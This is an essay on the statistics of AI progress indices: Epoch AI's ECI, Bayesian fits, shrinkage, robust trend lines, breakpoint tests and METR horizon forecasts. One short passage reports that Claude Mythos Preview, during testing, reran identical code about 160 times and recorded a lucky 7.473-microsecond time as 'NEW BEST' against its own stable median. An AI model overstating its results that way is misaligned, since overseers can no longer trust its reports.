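Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.2. System A scores 80% on X and 40% on Y. The formula puts A 7 points above X and 2 points below Y, so Y must be 9 points harder than X. System B was tested only on Y and scores 60%, which puts it 2 points above Y. B is therefore 4 points better than A, and the formula predicts it would score 90% on X.

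The comparison of B with X depends entirely on A. If few systems have taken both groups of tests, any error in their scores shifts all the estimates for one group relative to the other. Anthropic had this problem when it added hundreds of internal benchmarks to the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Hugo Bowne's site, so few scores connected these benchmarks to the public ones that Anthropic's internal values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

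*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the first version of the method, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks by least squares, with a penalty on large values. For an error bar, Epoch AI moved one system's ability away from its best value until the total misfit had risen by 5%. This shows how sensitive the fit is to that ability, but it does not correspond to any particular coverage, such as 90%. According to the paper, the fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any system has scored well on them, and this error affects all the leading systems together.

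### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The new model keeps the formula for the expected score and adds one for how much scores vary around it. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is the benchmark's noise level, so scores vary most at 50% and less towards 0% and 100%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together by drawing thousands of sets of values from the posterior, their probability distribution given the data. A system's published score is the average of its ability over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

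The formulas show how much one score can tell an analyst about ability. Dividing the standard deviation of the score by the rate at which the expected score rises with ability gives an error of about 2σ/(α√(μ(1 − μ))) ECI points. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems), with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If both had a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior, the errors would be roughly these:

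| Expected score | Error from one ARC-AGI score | Error from one WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 95% | 4.4 points | 11.5 points |
| 99% | 9.6 points | 25.1 points |

A leading system that scores near 100% on most older benchmarks has few informative scores, just as METR has few tasks long enough to test its leading system. Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

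Perfect scores cause a further difficulty because they give no reason to prefer one near-perfect value, such as 99.9%, to another, such as 99.99%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the first corresponds to an ability 33 points above the difficulty and the second to 44 points above. The fit allows for noise, so it does not treat either ability as exact. Epoch AI uses 99.9%, and Tim H criticised the influence of this rule, which matters most for the systems at the top.

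The model also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. Jaeho Lee at Epoch AI gave a counterexample after the release of GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and it led in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. One independent analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, therefore gave every system four abilities. Each ability then has its own frontier, and different systems may lead each one. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the spacing of ECI points comes from the modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so a 5-point gain may mean different things at different points on the scale.

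### Pulling weakly measured systems towards the rest

A joint model can also use information about other systems to correct a doubtful score. Suppose the abilities of the systems released around one date have a mean *m* and a standard deviation τ. If a system scores *y* with a standard error *s*, the best estimate of its ability is

(τ²*y* + *s*²*m*) / (τ² + *s*²).

The estimate stays near *y* when *s* is small and moves towards *m* when *s* is large. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

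The false Qwen3-Max score of 157.77 dates from September 2025, when GPT-5 held the record at 150. Typical releases in early 2026 were about 9 points below the record, with a standard deviation of 5, so *m* would be about 141. Qwen3-Max's published interval implies an *s* of about 5.2. Shrinkage then lowers the false score to 149, and GPT-5 keeps the record. But if the clerk had recorded an *s* of 1 point, the estimate would be 157.1, and the false record would stand. The method therefore protects against a false score only when the recorded error is large.

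The adjustment lowers a well-measured system's score only slightly. With the same assumptions, o1's score in December 2024 would have dropped by about 0.4 points, although it had just beaten the old record by 6. Claude Fable 5, which has a wider interval, would drop by 1.3 points. Some of that drop is unjustified, because the formula treats a flagship as part of the same group as small, cheap systems. A separate group for flagships would fix this, if the analyst could identify them without looking at the scores.

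Epoch AI's model gives each system's ability a flat prior, meaning that all values in a very wide range are equally plausible before the scores come in, so it does not shrink abilities. It does shrink the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels towards values typical of the whole set of benchmarks. This helps with a new benchmark that only a few systems have taken, since a few scores cannot determine its slope.

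### An interval for the maximum itself

An interval for the frontier, unlike one for GPT-6 Astra alone, must allow for the possibility that another system is better. It is easy to calculate from posterior draws, without deciding which system leads. Each draw contains a possible ability for every system. The analyst takes the highest ability in each draw among the systems released by a given date, then finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of these maxima.

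In September 2026, the top three scores were 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each has an independent normal posterior with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The 90% interval is 163.0–169.0 for Astra and 163.9–169.0 for the best of the three. The lower end rises because the maximum is low only if all three scores are low. Astra is the best system in 76% of posterior draws, Fable 5.1 in 21% and Sol in 3%.

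Real posterior draws also preserve the errors that systems share. If a benchmark is easier than the model estimates, every system that took it gets too high a score, but the differences between systems are more reliable than their individual scores. If half of the variance in the example were shared, the probability that Astra is better than Fable 5.1 would rise from 78% to 87%. Barry emphasised this as one advantage of the new ECI, because the old error bars did not allow direct comparisons.

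But with flat priors, the interval for the maximum is usually too high. The best of several scores already contains some luck, and each draw then adds more scatter around those scores. For four equally able systems with independent errors, this raises the average excess from 1.9 points to 2.6. The coverage of a nominal 90% interval is easy to work out in this case:

| Equally able leaders | Coverage of the 90% interval for the maximum |
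|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 35% |

Nearly every miss is above the true value. Shared errors reduce this upward bias, but maxima taken from Epoch AI's draws still have some of it.

Shrinkage is the natural remedy. The four highest scores of July 2026 lay within 1.5 points of one another. Noise alone would typically spread four equally able systems over 3.7 points, so those scores are no evidence that the four differ in ability. A model that estimates how much leading systems vary would pull the four estimates together, which would lower the maximum over the draws. Like other credible intervals, the model's intervals would have the right coverage only on average, and would too often miss the true score of a system that was well ahead of the others.

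METR's bootstrap could give an interval for the highest horizon in the same way. But METR resamples the tasks separately for each system, which would miss the errors the systems share. To capture them, an analyst would have to give all systems the same resampled tasks, refit every curve, and keep the highest horizon each time. The upward bias would remain, and would be worse when one system's interval has a long upper tail. For example, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of more than 60 hours in some resamples, and it would set the maximum in nearly all of those.

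## Fitting a trend line that one bad point cannot bend

People usually estimate the pace of progress by fitting a straight line through the records. Epoch AI fits its line to the 13 record-setters by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on each.

### Why the latest record pulls so hard

For scores *yᵢ* at dates *tᵢ* with mean date *t̄*, the least-squares slope is

*b* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)*yᵢ* / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)².

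The further a score's date is from the mean date, the more the score affects the slope. If Epoch AI's table had contained the false 157.77 for Qwen3-Max, an analyst at the end of 2025 would have had seven records, with Qwen3-Max as the latest. One extra point on that score would raise the slope by 0.58 points a year and the projection for the end of 2026 by 1.14 points, more than the error itself. One extra point on o3, near the middle, would raise the slope by only 0.01 points a year. An error in the earliest record would change the slope even more than one in the latest, in the opposite direction, but testers have had longer to find mistakes in it.

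Statisticians call such points leverage points. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) warn in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* that bad leverage points often go unnoticed because they pull the line towards themselves. The false score is 5.6 points above the line fitted to the other six records, but only 3.4 points above the line fitted to all seven.

### Standard errors that assume too much

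The textbook standard error of a slope assumes that the points were not selected for their height and that their errors are independent, and records violate both assumptions.

A statistically significant trend through records is no evidence of progress, because every record is higher than all earlier ones by definition. Kendall's test measures a trend by counting how many pairs of points rise. In a list of records every pair rises, so with five records the *p*-value is always 2/5!, or 1.7%. The first 61 releases in the worked series produced five records, about as many as chance would give without any progress.

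The records also build on one another, so a lucky step raises everything after it. For 13 evenly spaced points of a random walk, the usual standard error of the least-squares slope is about a quarter of the correct one. The least-squares slope of the worked series is 14.2 ± 1.4 points a year (a 95% interval). Treating its 12 steps as independent draws gives 14.9 ± 6.7. This second interval is probably too wide, because a random walk with steps this variable would scatter around its fitted line with a variance of about 2.4, and the records' variance is only 1.3. The real uncertainty is probably between the two.

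Epoch AI computes its 90% interval for the pace by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. The interval accounts for errors in the scores but not for the chance that developers would have released stronger or weaker systems.

### Lines that resist a wrong score

The Theil–Sen estimator is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points:

*b* = median of (*yⱼ* − *yᵢ*)/(*tⱼ* − *tᵢ*).

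The line's height is then the median of *yᵢ* − *btᵢ*. If a share ε of the points is wrong, a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs is still sound. That share stays above one half until ε reaches 29.3%, the breakdown point. The false score among the seven records spoils 6 of the 21 pairs. Two wrong records would spoil 11, more than half, and could move the median slope arbitrarily far.

Peter Huber's M-estimator replaces the squared residual with a penalty that grows more slowly for large residuals. If *r* is the residual divided by the noise σ, the penalty is *r*²/2 for |*r*| up to a threshold *k*, usually 1.345, and *k*|*r*| − *k*²/2 beyond it. With that threshold, a point's pull on the line stops growing once the point is 1.345σ away, but it does not fall to zero.

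An analyst can instead assume that the errors follow Student's *t*-distribution, which makes large errors much less surprising than the normal distribution does. With 4 degrees of freedom, maximum likelihood gives a point at a distance of *r*σ from the line the weight 5/(4 + *r*²). A point 1σ away has a weight of 1, a point 5σ away has 0.17, and very distant points hardly count. However, the likelihood can have several peaks, so the fitted line may depend on where the search starts.

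Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, ignores the worst-fitting points and chooses the line that minimises the sum of the *h* smallest squared residuals. According to *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022), its breakdown point can reach 50%, compared with 1/*n* for ordinary least squares.

The table shows the results of these methods on the records known at the end of 2025, with and without the false score. The Huber and Student-*t* fits assume noise of 1 point. Least trimmed squares keeps 7 of the 9 true records, or 5 of the 7 in the list with the false score. The last row uses all 84 releases up to that date.

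| Method | Breakdown point | Slope, true scores | Slope, false score | Projection for end of 2026, true scores | Projection, false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/*n* | 13.1 | 17.3 | 168.0 | 176.4 |
| Huber | 1/*n* | 13.2 | 15.4 | 168.2 | 172.6 |
| Student-*t* | 1/*n* | 13.2 | 15.0 | 168.2 | 171.7 |
| Theil–Sen | 29.3% | 13.3 | 15.2 | 168.3 | 171.6 |
| Least trimmed squares | up to 50% | 12.4 | 11.4 | 167.3 | 165.7 |
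| 90% quantile, all releases | 1/*n* | 14.8 | 15.5 | 169.8 | 171.4 |

The Huber, Student-*t* and quantile fits have a breakdown point of 1/*n* only because the definition allows wrong dates as well as wrong scores. A system dated 2205 instead of 2025 could give any of these lines any slope. Release dates are easy to check, so this matters less than it seems. With correct dates, changing the false score from 157.77 to 300 leaves the Huber slope at 15.4, and the Student-*t* slope falls to 14.1 because the fit now gives the point almost no weight.

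Least trimmed squares has the best breakdown point, but here it discards correct records. From the faulty list it correctly drops Qwen3-Max but also drops o1-mini, whose score is correct. From the true records it drops o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro. Dropping o1 and o3 instead would have fitted almost as well and given a slope of 14.0 rather than 12.4. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) warns that removing too many points can leave a line that no longer describes the relationship of interest. Removing two of nine records may already be too much.

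### What a resistant line cannot restore

On the faulty list, the Theil–Sen slope is 15.2, still well above the correct 13.3. The false score itself causes only a small part of that gap. If the analyst deleted Qwen3-Max from the list of seven records, Theil–Sen would still give 14.7 and least squares 14.0, because GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro would still be missing. No method that starts from the list can restore them, whatever its breakdown point. Siegel's repeated median, which has a breakdown point of 50%, gives 15.0.

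A resistant fit therefore has to start from the full set of releases. Removing the false score before taking the running maximum matters more than the choice of estimator. If the analyst does this with Epoch AI's full table, the three missing records reappear and least squares gives 13.1.

Another solution is to choose the points by a rule that ignores their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis on "named releases", meaning the main numbered systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions did not change. A false score for an Alibaba system could not have affected the repeated analysis, but the rule would also miss a real breakthrough by a fourth company.

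### High quantiles of all releases

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It fits a line that a chosen share τ of the points should lie below, by minimising

Σ ρ(*yᵢ* − *a* − *btᵢ*), where ρ(*u*) = τ*u* for *u* ≥ 0 and (1 − τ)|*u*| for *u* < 0.

At τ = 0.9, quantile regression penalizes a point above the line nine times as much as a point equally far below it, so about a tenth of the points end up above the fitted line. The order-α frontier also uses a quantile, but it lags when scores rise because it compares each date with all earlier systems. Quantile regression avoids this lag by estimating the trend and the quantile together.

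For the 84 releases, the line passes through o1-preview and o3-mini, with eight systems above it. The false score adds one more point above the line and raises its slope only from 14.8 to 15.5 points a year. A false score of 300 would have the same effect, as with the order-α frontier. Several false scores at the latest dates are more dangerous. If the scores of the last four releases of 2025 had all been badly wrong, they could have raised the slope without limit.

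The line describes strong systems generally, so its slope also depends on how many small systems developers release. The line's uncertainty is also hard to estimate. In *Extremal Quantile Regression*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) suggest relying on the usual normal approximation only with at least 30 tail points per coefficient. A straight line has two coefficients, and a tenth of 84 releases gives about four points for each. Reaching 30 would take 600 releases, or more than eight years at the current rate.

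With fewer points, extreme-value theory gives a better approximation. The ordinary bootstrap fails here for much the same reason as it does for the maximum. In *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009) obtained usable intervals by dividing the estimate's error by the distance between two nearby quantile lines, calculated from the data. The distribution of this ratio then depends on the tail shape ξ, and the analyst can approximate that distribution by simulating data with the same ξ or by taking subsamples.

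Both routes are hard to apply to AI systems. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend estimating ξ from a tail of at least 30 points per coefficient, so the original shortage of data remains. Subsampling does not require ξ, but their suggested subsample size of 50 + √*n* gives 59 of the 84 releases, which is most of the data. The theory also assumes that extreme values rarely occur close together, but two of the eight systems above the line, o3 and o4-mini, came from the same company on the same day.

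### Fits that only have to rise

An analyst who doubts that the trend is linear can assume only that the frontier never falls. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data in squared error. Whenever a score is followed by a lower one, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value is lower than the one before it.

Isotonic regression returns a list of records unchanged, errors included, because the scores in the list never fall. It can correct an error only if the data include later, lower scores. When fitted to the nine true records and the false Qwen3-Max score of 157.77, it averages that score with the next two, 150.29 and 153.06. The estimate is 153.7 from 24 September until 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro raises it to the correct 155.07. On 24 September it is 3.7 points too high, about half the error of the running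 maximum.

Isotonic regression fitted to all releases follows the typical system instead of the best one. Fitting high quantiles instead of averages fixes this, but the most recent score remains a problem. The fit lowers a score that is too high only when later scores are lower, so it leaves a high latest score uncorrected. The method also gives no forecast, because beyond the last date the curve can only stay flat or rise by an unknown amount.

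### Weighting scores by their uncertainty

Both Epoch AI fits weight all scores equally, however wide their intervals. The standard alternative is to weight each score by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ is the score's standard error and τ is now how far true abilities typically scatter around the trend. Without τ, GPT-5 would have infinite weight in the worked series, because it fixes the scale and so has no interval. The line would then have to pass through it.

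With τ set to 1 point, the nine true records give a slope of 12.6 points a year. With the false score, the slope depends on the standard error the clerk entered for it. Qwen3-Max's published interval implies a standard error of 5.2, which gives the false score so little weight that the slope rises only to 13.7, mostly because of the missing records. If the clerk had entered a standard error of 1, the slope would be 16.5. Like shrinkage, weighting therefore helps only when the recorded error is large.

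Weighting also makes the line slow to reflect a real jump. The newest systems tend to have the widest intervals, and with the same τ, Claude Fable 5 has about a third of the weight of o1. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that most benchmarks in its own version of the ECI were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left the system's score with large error bars. If a system like that were a real breakthrough, a weighted fit would give it less weight until harder tests existed.

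### A breakthrough and a mistake look alike

Resistant methods reduce the influence of any score that lies far from the others, including correct ones. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.67, which is 8.4 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning systems and above the 90% prediction interval, which ended at 139.2. The false Qwen3-Max score is 5.8 points above the line for reasoning systems, where the interval ended at 155.5. Epoch AI fitted both lines later, but the comparison shows that a rule strict enough to reject the false score would also have rejected the most important advance in the series.

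How much to doubt a large lead depends on how common gross errors are. Suppose about 1.2% of releases are genuine records with a lead of at least 7.8 points, as nine records in 84 releases and Erdil and Sevilla's spread of step sizes imply. If 0.25% of releases have an error that produces such a lead, a lead this large is real about five times out of six. If a repeat test reproduces 95% of real leads but only 5% of false ones, a successful repeat raises the probability that the lead is real to 99%, and a failed one lowers it to 20%. The error rates are guesses, but they show that one repeat can do far more than the choice of estimator to establish whether a lead is real.

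Repeating a test is only useful if the tester keeps the typical result instead of the best one. During testing, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up some code. The model then reran identical code in about 160 further experiments and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. Keeping the best of many noisy results overstates performance, and more repeats make the error larger.

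Repeating the test catches copying mistakes and faulty runs but not contamination, because a system that has seen the questions will do well on them every time. Detecting contamination requires a second benchmark, ideally with private questions. Anthropic checked its index in a similar way by refitting it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and by removing whole families of benchmarks.

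Another check is to refit the line with one record left out at a time. With the faulty list, leaving out any of the six true records gives a slope between 17.3 and 18.5, but leaving out Qwen3-Max gives 14.0. With the true records, the slope stays between 11.8 and 13.7. The check shows which score the trend depends on, but a real jump at the end of the series would stand out in the same way.

The check can also miss errors in pairs. If Alibaba had released a second system a week later with a false score of 158.5, the slope would be 18.9. Leaving out either false score would lower it only to 17.3 or 17.7, because the other would still pull the slope up. Statisticians call this masking. Hubert and colleagues describe a Philips production line where engineers took nine measurements of each of 677 television parts. A standard outlier check found only a few isolated outliers. A resistant version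 found that nearly all the parts from 491 to 565 were abnormal.

Often the only remaining option is to wait and see whether other systems come close to the record score. Within 69 days of o1's release, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all come within 3 points of its score. After the same number of days, the false Qwen3-Max score would still have been 4.7 points above every other score. A long lead is only suggestive of an error, since GPT-4 held a real lead for about a year.

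A surprising score is hard to judge when it is the latest one, as Claude Mythos Preview's was. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that the system was 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier systems, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals five months of extra progress. Anthropic estimated that its pace had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it put the change in slope. Nearly all of that range comes from a single new point. To see how unusual the point was, Anthropic also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release and checked whether every new system had seemed like a break in the trend at the time.

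The next system, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 points above the old trend. It didn't change Anthropic's estimate, because the method ignores any system that doesn't set a record. A line through all of Anthropic's main releases would have taken it into account. The post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably an outlier.

METR's time horizon could have served as a second measure, but METR could only say that an early version of Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached 16.6 hours by the April announcement. METR's lower bound is therefore consistent with a system on trend or far above it.

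## Choosing the shape of the trend: breakpoints, acceleration and extrapolation

A resistant fit reduces the effect of wrong scores on a trend line, but it doesn't ensure that the line has the right shape. The shape may hardly matter within the range of the data, where a gentle curve and a straight line can differ by less than a point, but it can matter more than everything else in a forecast several years ahead.

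Whether a trend looks straight depends on the scale. On METR's logarithmic axis, steady doubling makes a straight line, so an upward bend means growth faster than exponential. On the ECI, a straight line means gaining the same number of points every year. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. Time *t* is in years, and the constants differ from row to row.

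| Shape | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning systems, another for the rest | Can jump and change once |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two joined lines | Changes once or never |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
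| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI constrained the five curves at the bottom so that they could not slow down. The candidates did not include an S-curve, which speeds up and then levels off towards a ceiling.

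### Scoring a shape

A more flexible shape nearly always fits past data better, so analysts penalise extra parameters. If *L* is the highest likelihood that a shape with *k* parameters can reach on *n* observations, the two usual scores are

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L* and BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*.

Lower scores are better, and a gap of Δ between two AIC scores corresponds to an evidence ratio of *e*^(Δ/2). Both formulas assume independent errors and a large sample. With few observations, AIC favours complicated shapes, so the standard correction adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the score.

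*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* illustrates why the correction matters. It fits three shapes to the running maximum of each of five benchmarks: a straight line, a logistic curve (a symmetrical S) and a Gompertz curve (an S that levels off more gradually than it rises). Each S-curve has four parameters, but each running maximum has only 7 to 10 points.

| Benchmark | Points | Best S-curve, AIC | Line, AIC | Best S-curve, corrected | Line, corrected |
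|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 45.9 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.0 |

Uncorrected AIC selects an S-curve for all three of these benchmarks and a line for the other two. After the correction, it selects an S-curve only for GPQA Diamond, and by a narrow margin. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score. The paper describes its results as provisional because the sample is small.

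Cross-validation avoids the penalty by testing predictions directly. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each shape to the rest, and compares the errors on the hidden part. For a trend, the hidden part should come later than the rest, because filling a gap between known points is much easier than forecasting. The method assumes that the coming months will relate to the past as the hidden months did. Accurate forecasts six months ahead are also only weak evidence that a shape will forecast well six years ahead.

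### Filling in the days

Some analysts turn the running maximum into a daily series by repeating the standing record every day until the next one. The worked series then grows from 13 points to 636, although it still contains only 13 scores. The score for o1 appears 104 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 times, only because o1's record lasted longer.

| | 13 records | 636 daily values |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares slope, points a year | 14.2 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 0.2 |
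| Yearly rise in pace, from a quadratic fit | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| *p*-value for that rise | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Shape that AIC prefers | Straight line | Quadratic |

The daily series gives a weaker estimate of acceleration, yet the estimate comes out as statistically significant because the formulas treat each day as independent evidence, which shrinks the interval for the slope by a factor of seven. Joining the records with sloping lines removes the flat steps, but neighbouring days still carry the same information. An analyst who wants daily values should resample or leave out whole stretches of time, never single days.

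### A break or a jump

Epoch AI first tested for a break using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 record-setters on an extended ECI, tried 5,000 break dates, and for each date fitted two straight lines that had to meet there. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The same method applied to METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

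The two-line fit had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for a single line, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of two lines. The small-sample correction reduces that to about 4. Even this overstates the evidence for a break, because AIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. If there was no break, there is no true date to estimate, and picking the best of 5,000 dates lets the two-line fit match the noise more closely than an ordinary parameter would.

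Epoch AI also drew 2,000 resamples of the 17 points, and the two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of them. But a resample of 17 points contains only about 11 distinct points on average, and AIC treats the duplicates as independent, which again favours the more complicated shape. The 90% intervals are a better guide to the uncertainty. They run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint date.

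That interval for the date ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning systems in September 2024, which is odd if those systems caused the acceleration. The likely reason is that the lines before and after the breakpoint have to meet, so they can approximate a jump only by bending too early. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning systems and 6 for the others. On the day the first reasoning systems came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning system existed.

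### What survived Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI's April 2026 study allowed for a jump in the trend and used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML. It also defined the frontier in four ways: the record-setters, the main numbered releases of three companies, a daily running maximum, and a daily series that joins the records with sloping lines.

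To compare the eight shapes, Epoch AI fitted each to the early data, predicted everything later, added one observation to the early data, and repeated. Before seeing the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. To find shapes nearly as good as the best, it reran the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the series for the daily versions, and kept any shape that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of reruns.

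A single straight line from 2023 onwards performed clearly worse than the alternatives on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning split did best on all three, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning systems. This finding held for all four definitions of the frontier. The estimated rate of growth was less robust, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as accurately on any one measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the rate precisely.

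On WeirdML, the comparison favored a straight line over one with a breakpoint. WeirdML gives a system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning systems, so the test could also easily have missed a break. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly on programming and mathematics tasks, which are the easiest for developers to train on because a computer can check the answers.

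Support from three of the four measures is weaker than it seems, because FrontierMath feeds both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the same companies' releases drive all the measures. The forecasts also overlap. Epoch AI's test of the ECI started in June 2024, so fewer than four separate six-month periods fit before the study appeared. The reasoning split also had the benefit of hindsight, because people divided systems into these two groups only after reasoning systems had proved much stronger.

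### How soon an acceleration would show

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly its method would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. The researchers generated artificial benchmark scores from a known trend with a break and used them to estimate each system's ability. They then fitted two joined lines to the best systems' estimated abilities and flagged an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

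With moderate noise, a twofold acceleration was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all systems sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

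This speed comes with false alarms. When the artificial trend had no break, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to 40%. The researchers recommend the method for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

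The worked series gained a record about every 53 days, or one or two every three months. The pace estimated from two scores three months apart, each with noise of 1.8 points, has a standard deviation of about 10 points a year. Over three months, a doubling of the usual pace of 14 points a year would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise.

On real data, the same procedure put a break in April 2024, with the slope rising by a factor of 1.95. This was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the clearest acceleration in the record.

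### Four futures from one dataset

Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates task difficulty, each system's ability and the trend in ability together. Moss tried fitting the trend as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Here a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

All four fitted about equally well. Moss compared them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. If the procedure leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, this is not a severe test of the trend, because a system's results on all the other tasks already determine its ability. The forecasts were very different:

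| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years | 95% credible interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Moss chose 125 years with the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated coding in mind. It is a very long extrapolation, since there are fewer than 8 doublings between GPT-4's 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and reaching 125 working years would take about 14 more. Moss also says the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

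Thomas Kwa of METR defended the simple exponential in a comment on Moss's post. METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa doubted that Moss's other curves would fit those early systems. He guessed that a straight line and a very slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole range. When Moss added the older systems, the four shapes still scored within about 3 points of one another.

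The longer history is evidence against a strongly curved trend, but it doesn't clearly support a constant doubling time, because it contains the kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss left out a trend with a break because the fits took too long to run. The best reason to use a straight line is practical, since its two parameters make its forecast less sensitive than a quadratic's to a few surprising systems.

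### Averaging over shapes

An analyst who can't tell which shape is right can include several. If shape *j* gives a forecast with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the analyst gives it a weight *wⱼ*, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined forecast has a mean μ = Σ *wⱼ*μⱼ and a variance of

Σ *wⱼ*[σⱼ² + (μⱼ − μ)²].

The second term inside the brackets widens the interval when the shapes give different estimates. A common choice is to make the weights proportional to *e*^(−AIC/2). The table shows the results for the 13 records in the worked series, under the usual assumption of independent errors.

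| Shape | Weight | Forecast for the end of 2027 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 58% | 184.1 | 1.9 |
| Quadratic | 42% | 191.3 | 7.1 |
| Average | | 187.1 | 6.0 |

The combined forecast is three times as uncertain as the straight-line forecast alone, mostly because the quadratic's curvature is poorly determined. Epoch AI's published prediction intervals for the ECI account for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but they are based on a straight line throughout.

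Moss considers a believer in faster-than-exponential growth who gives the quadratic and the power law equal weight. Splitting the weight evenly between the straight line and the quadratic instead would give a 95% interval for the date of the 125-year horizon of roughly late 2028 to mid-2033. That interval is nearly five years wide, compared with a little over two for the straight line alone.

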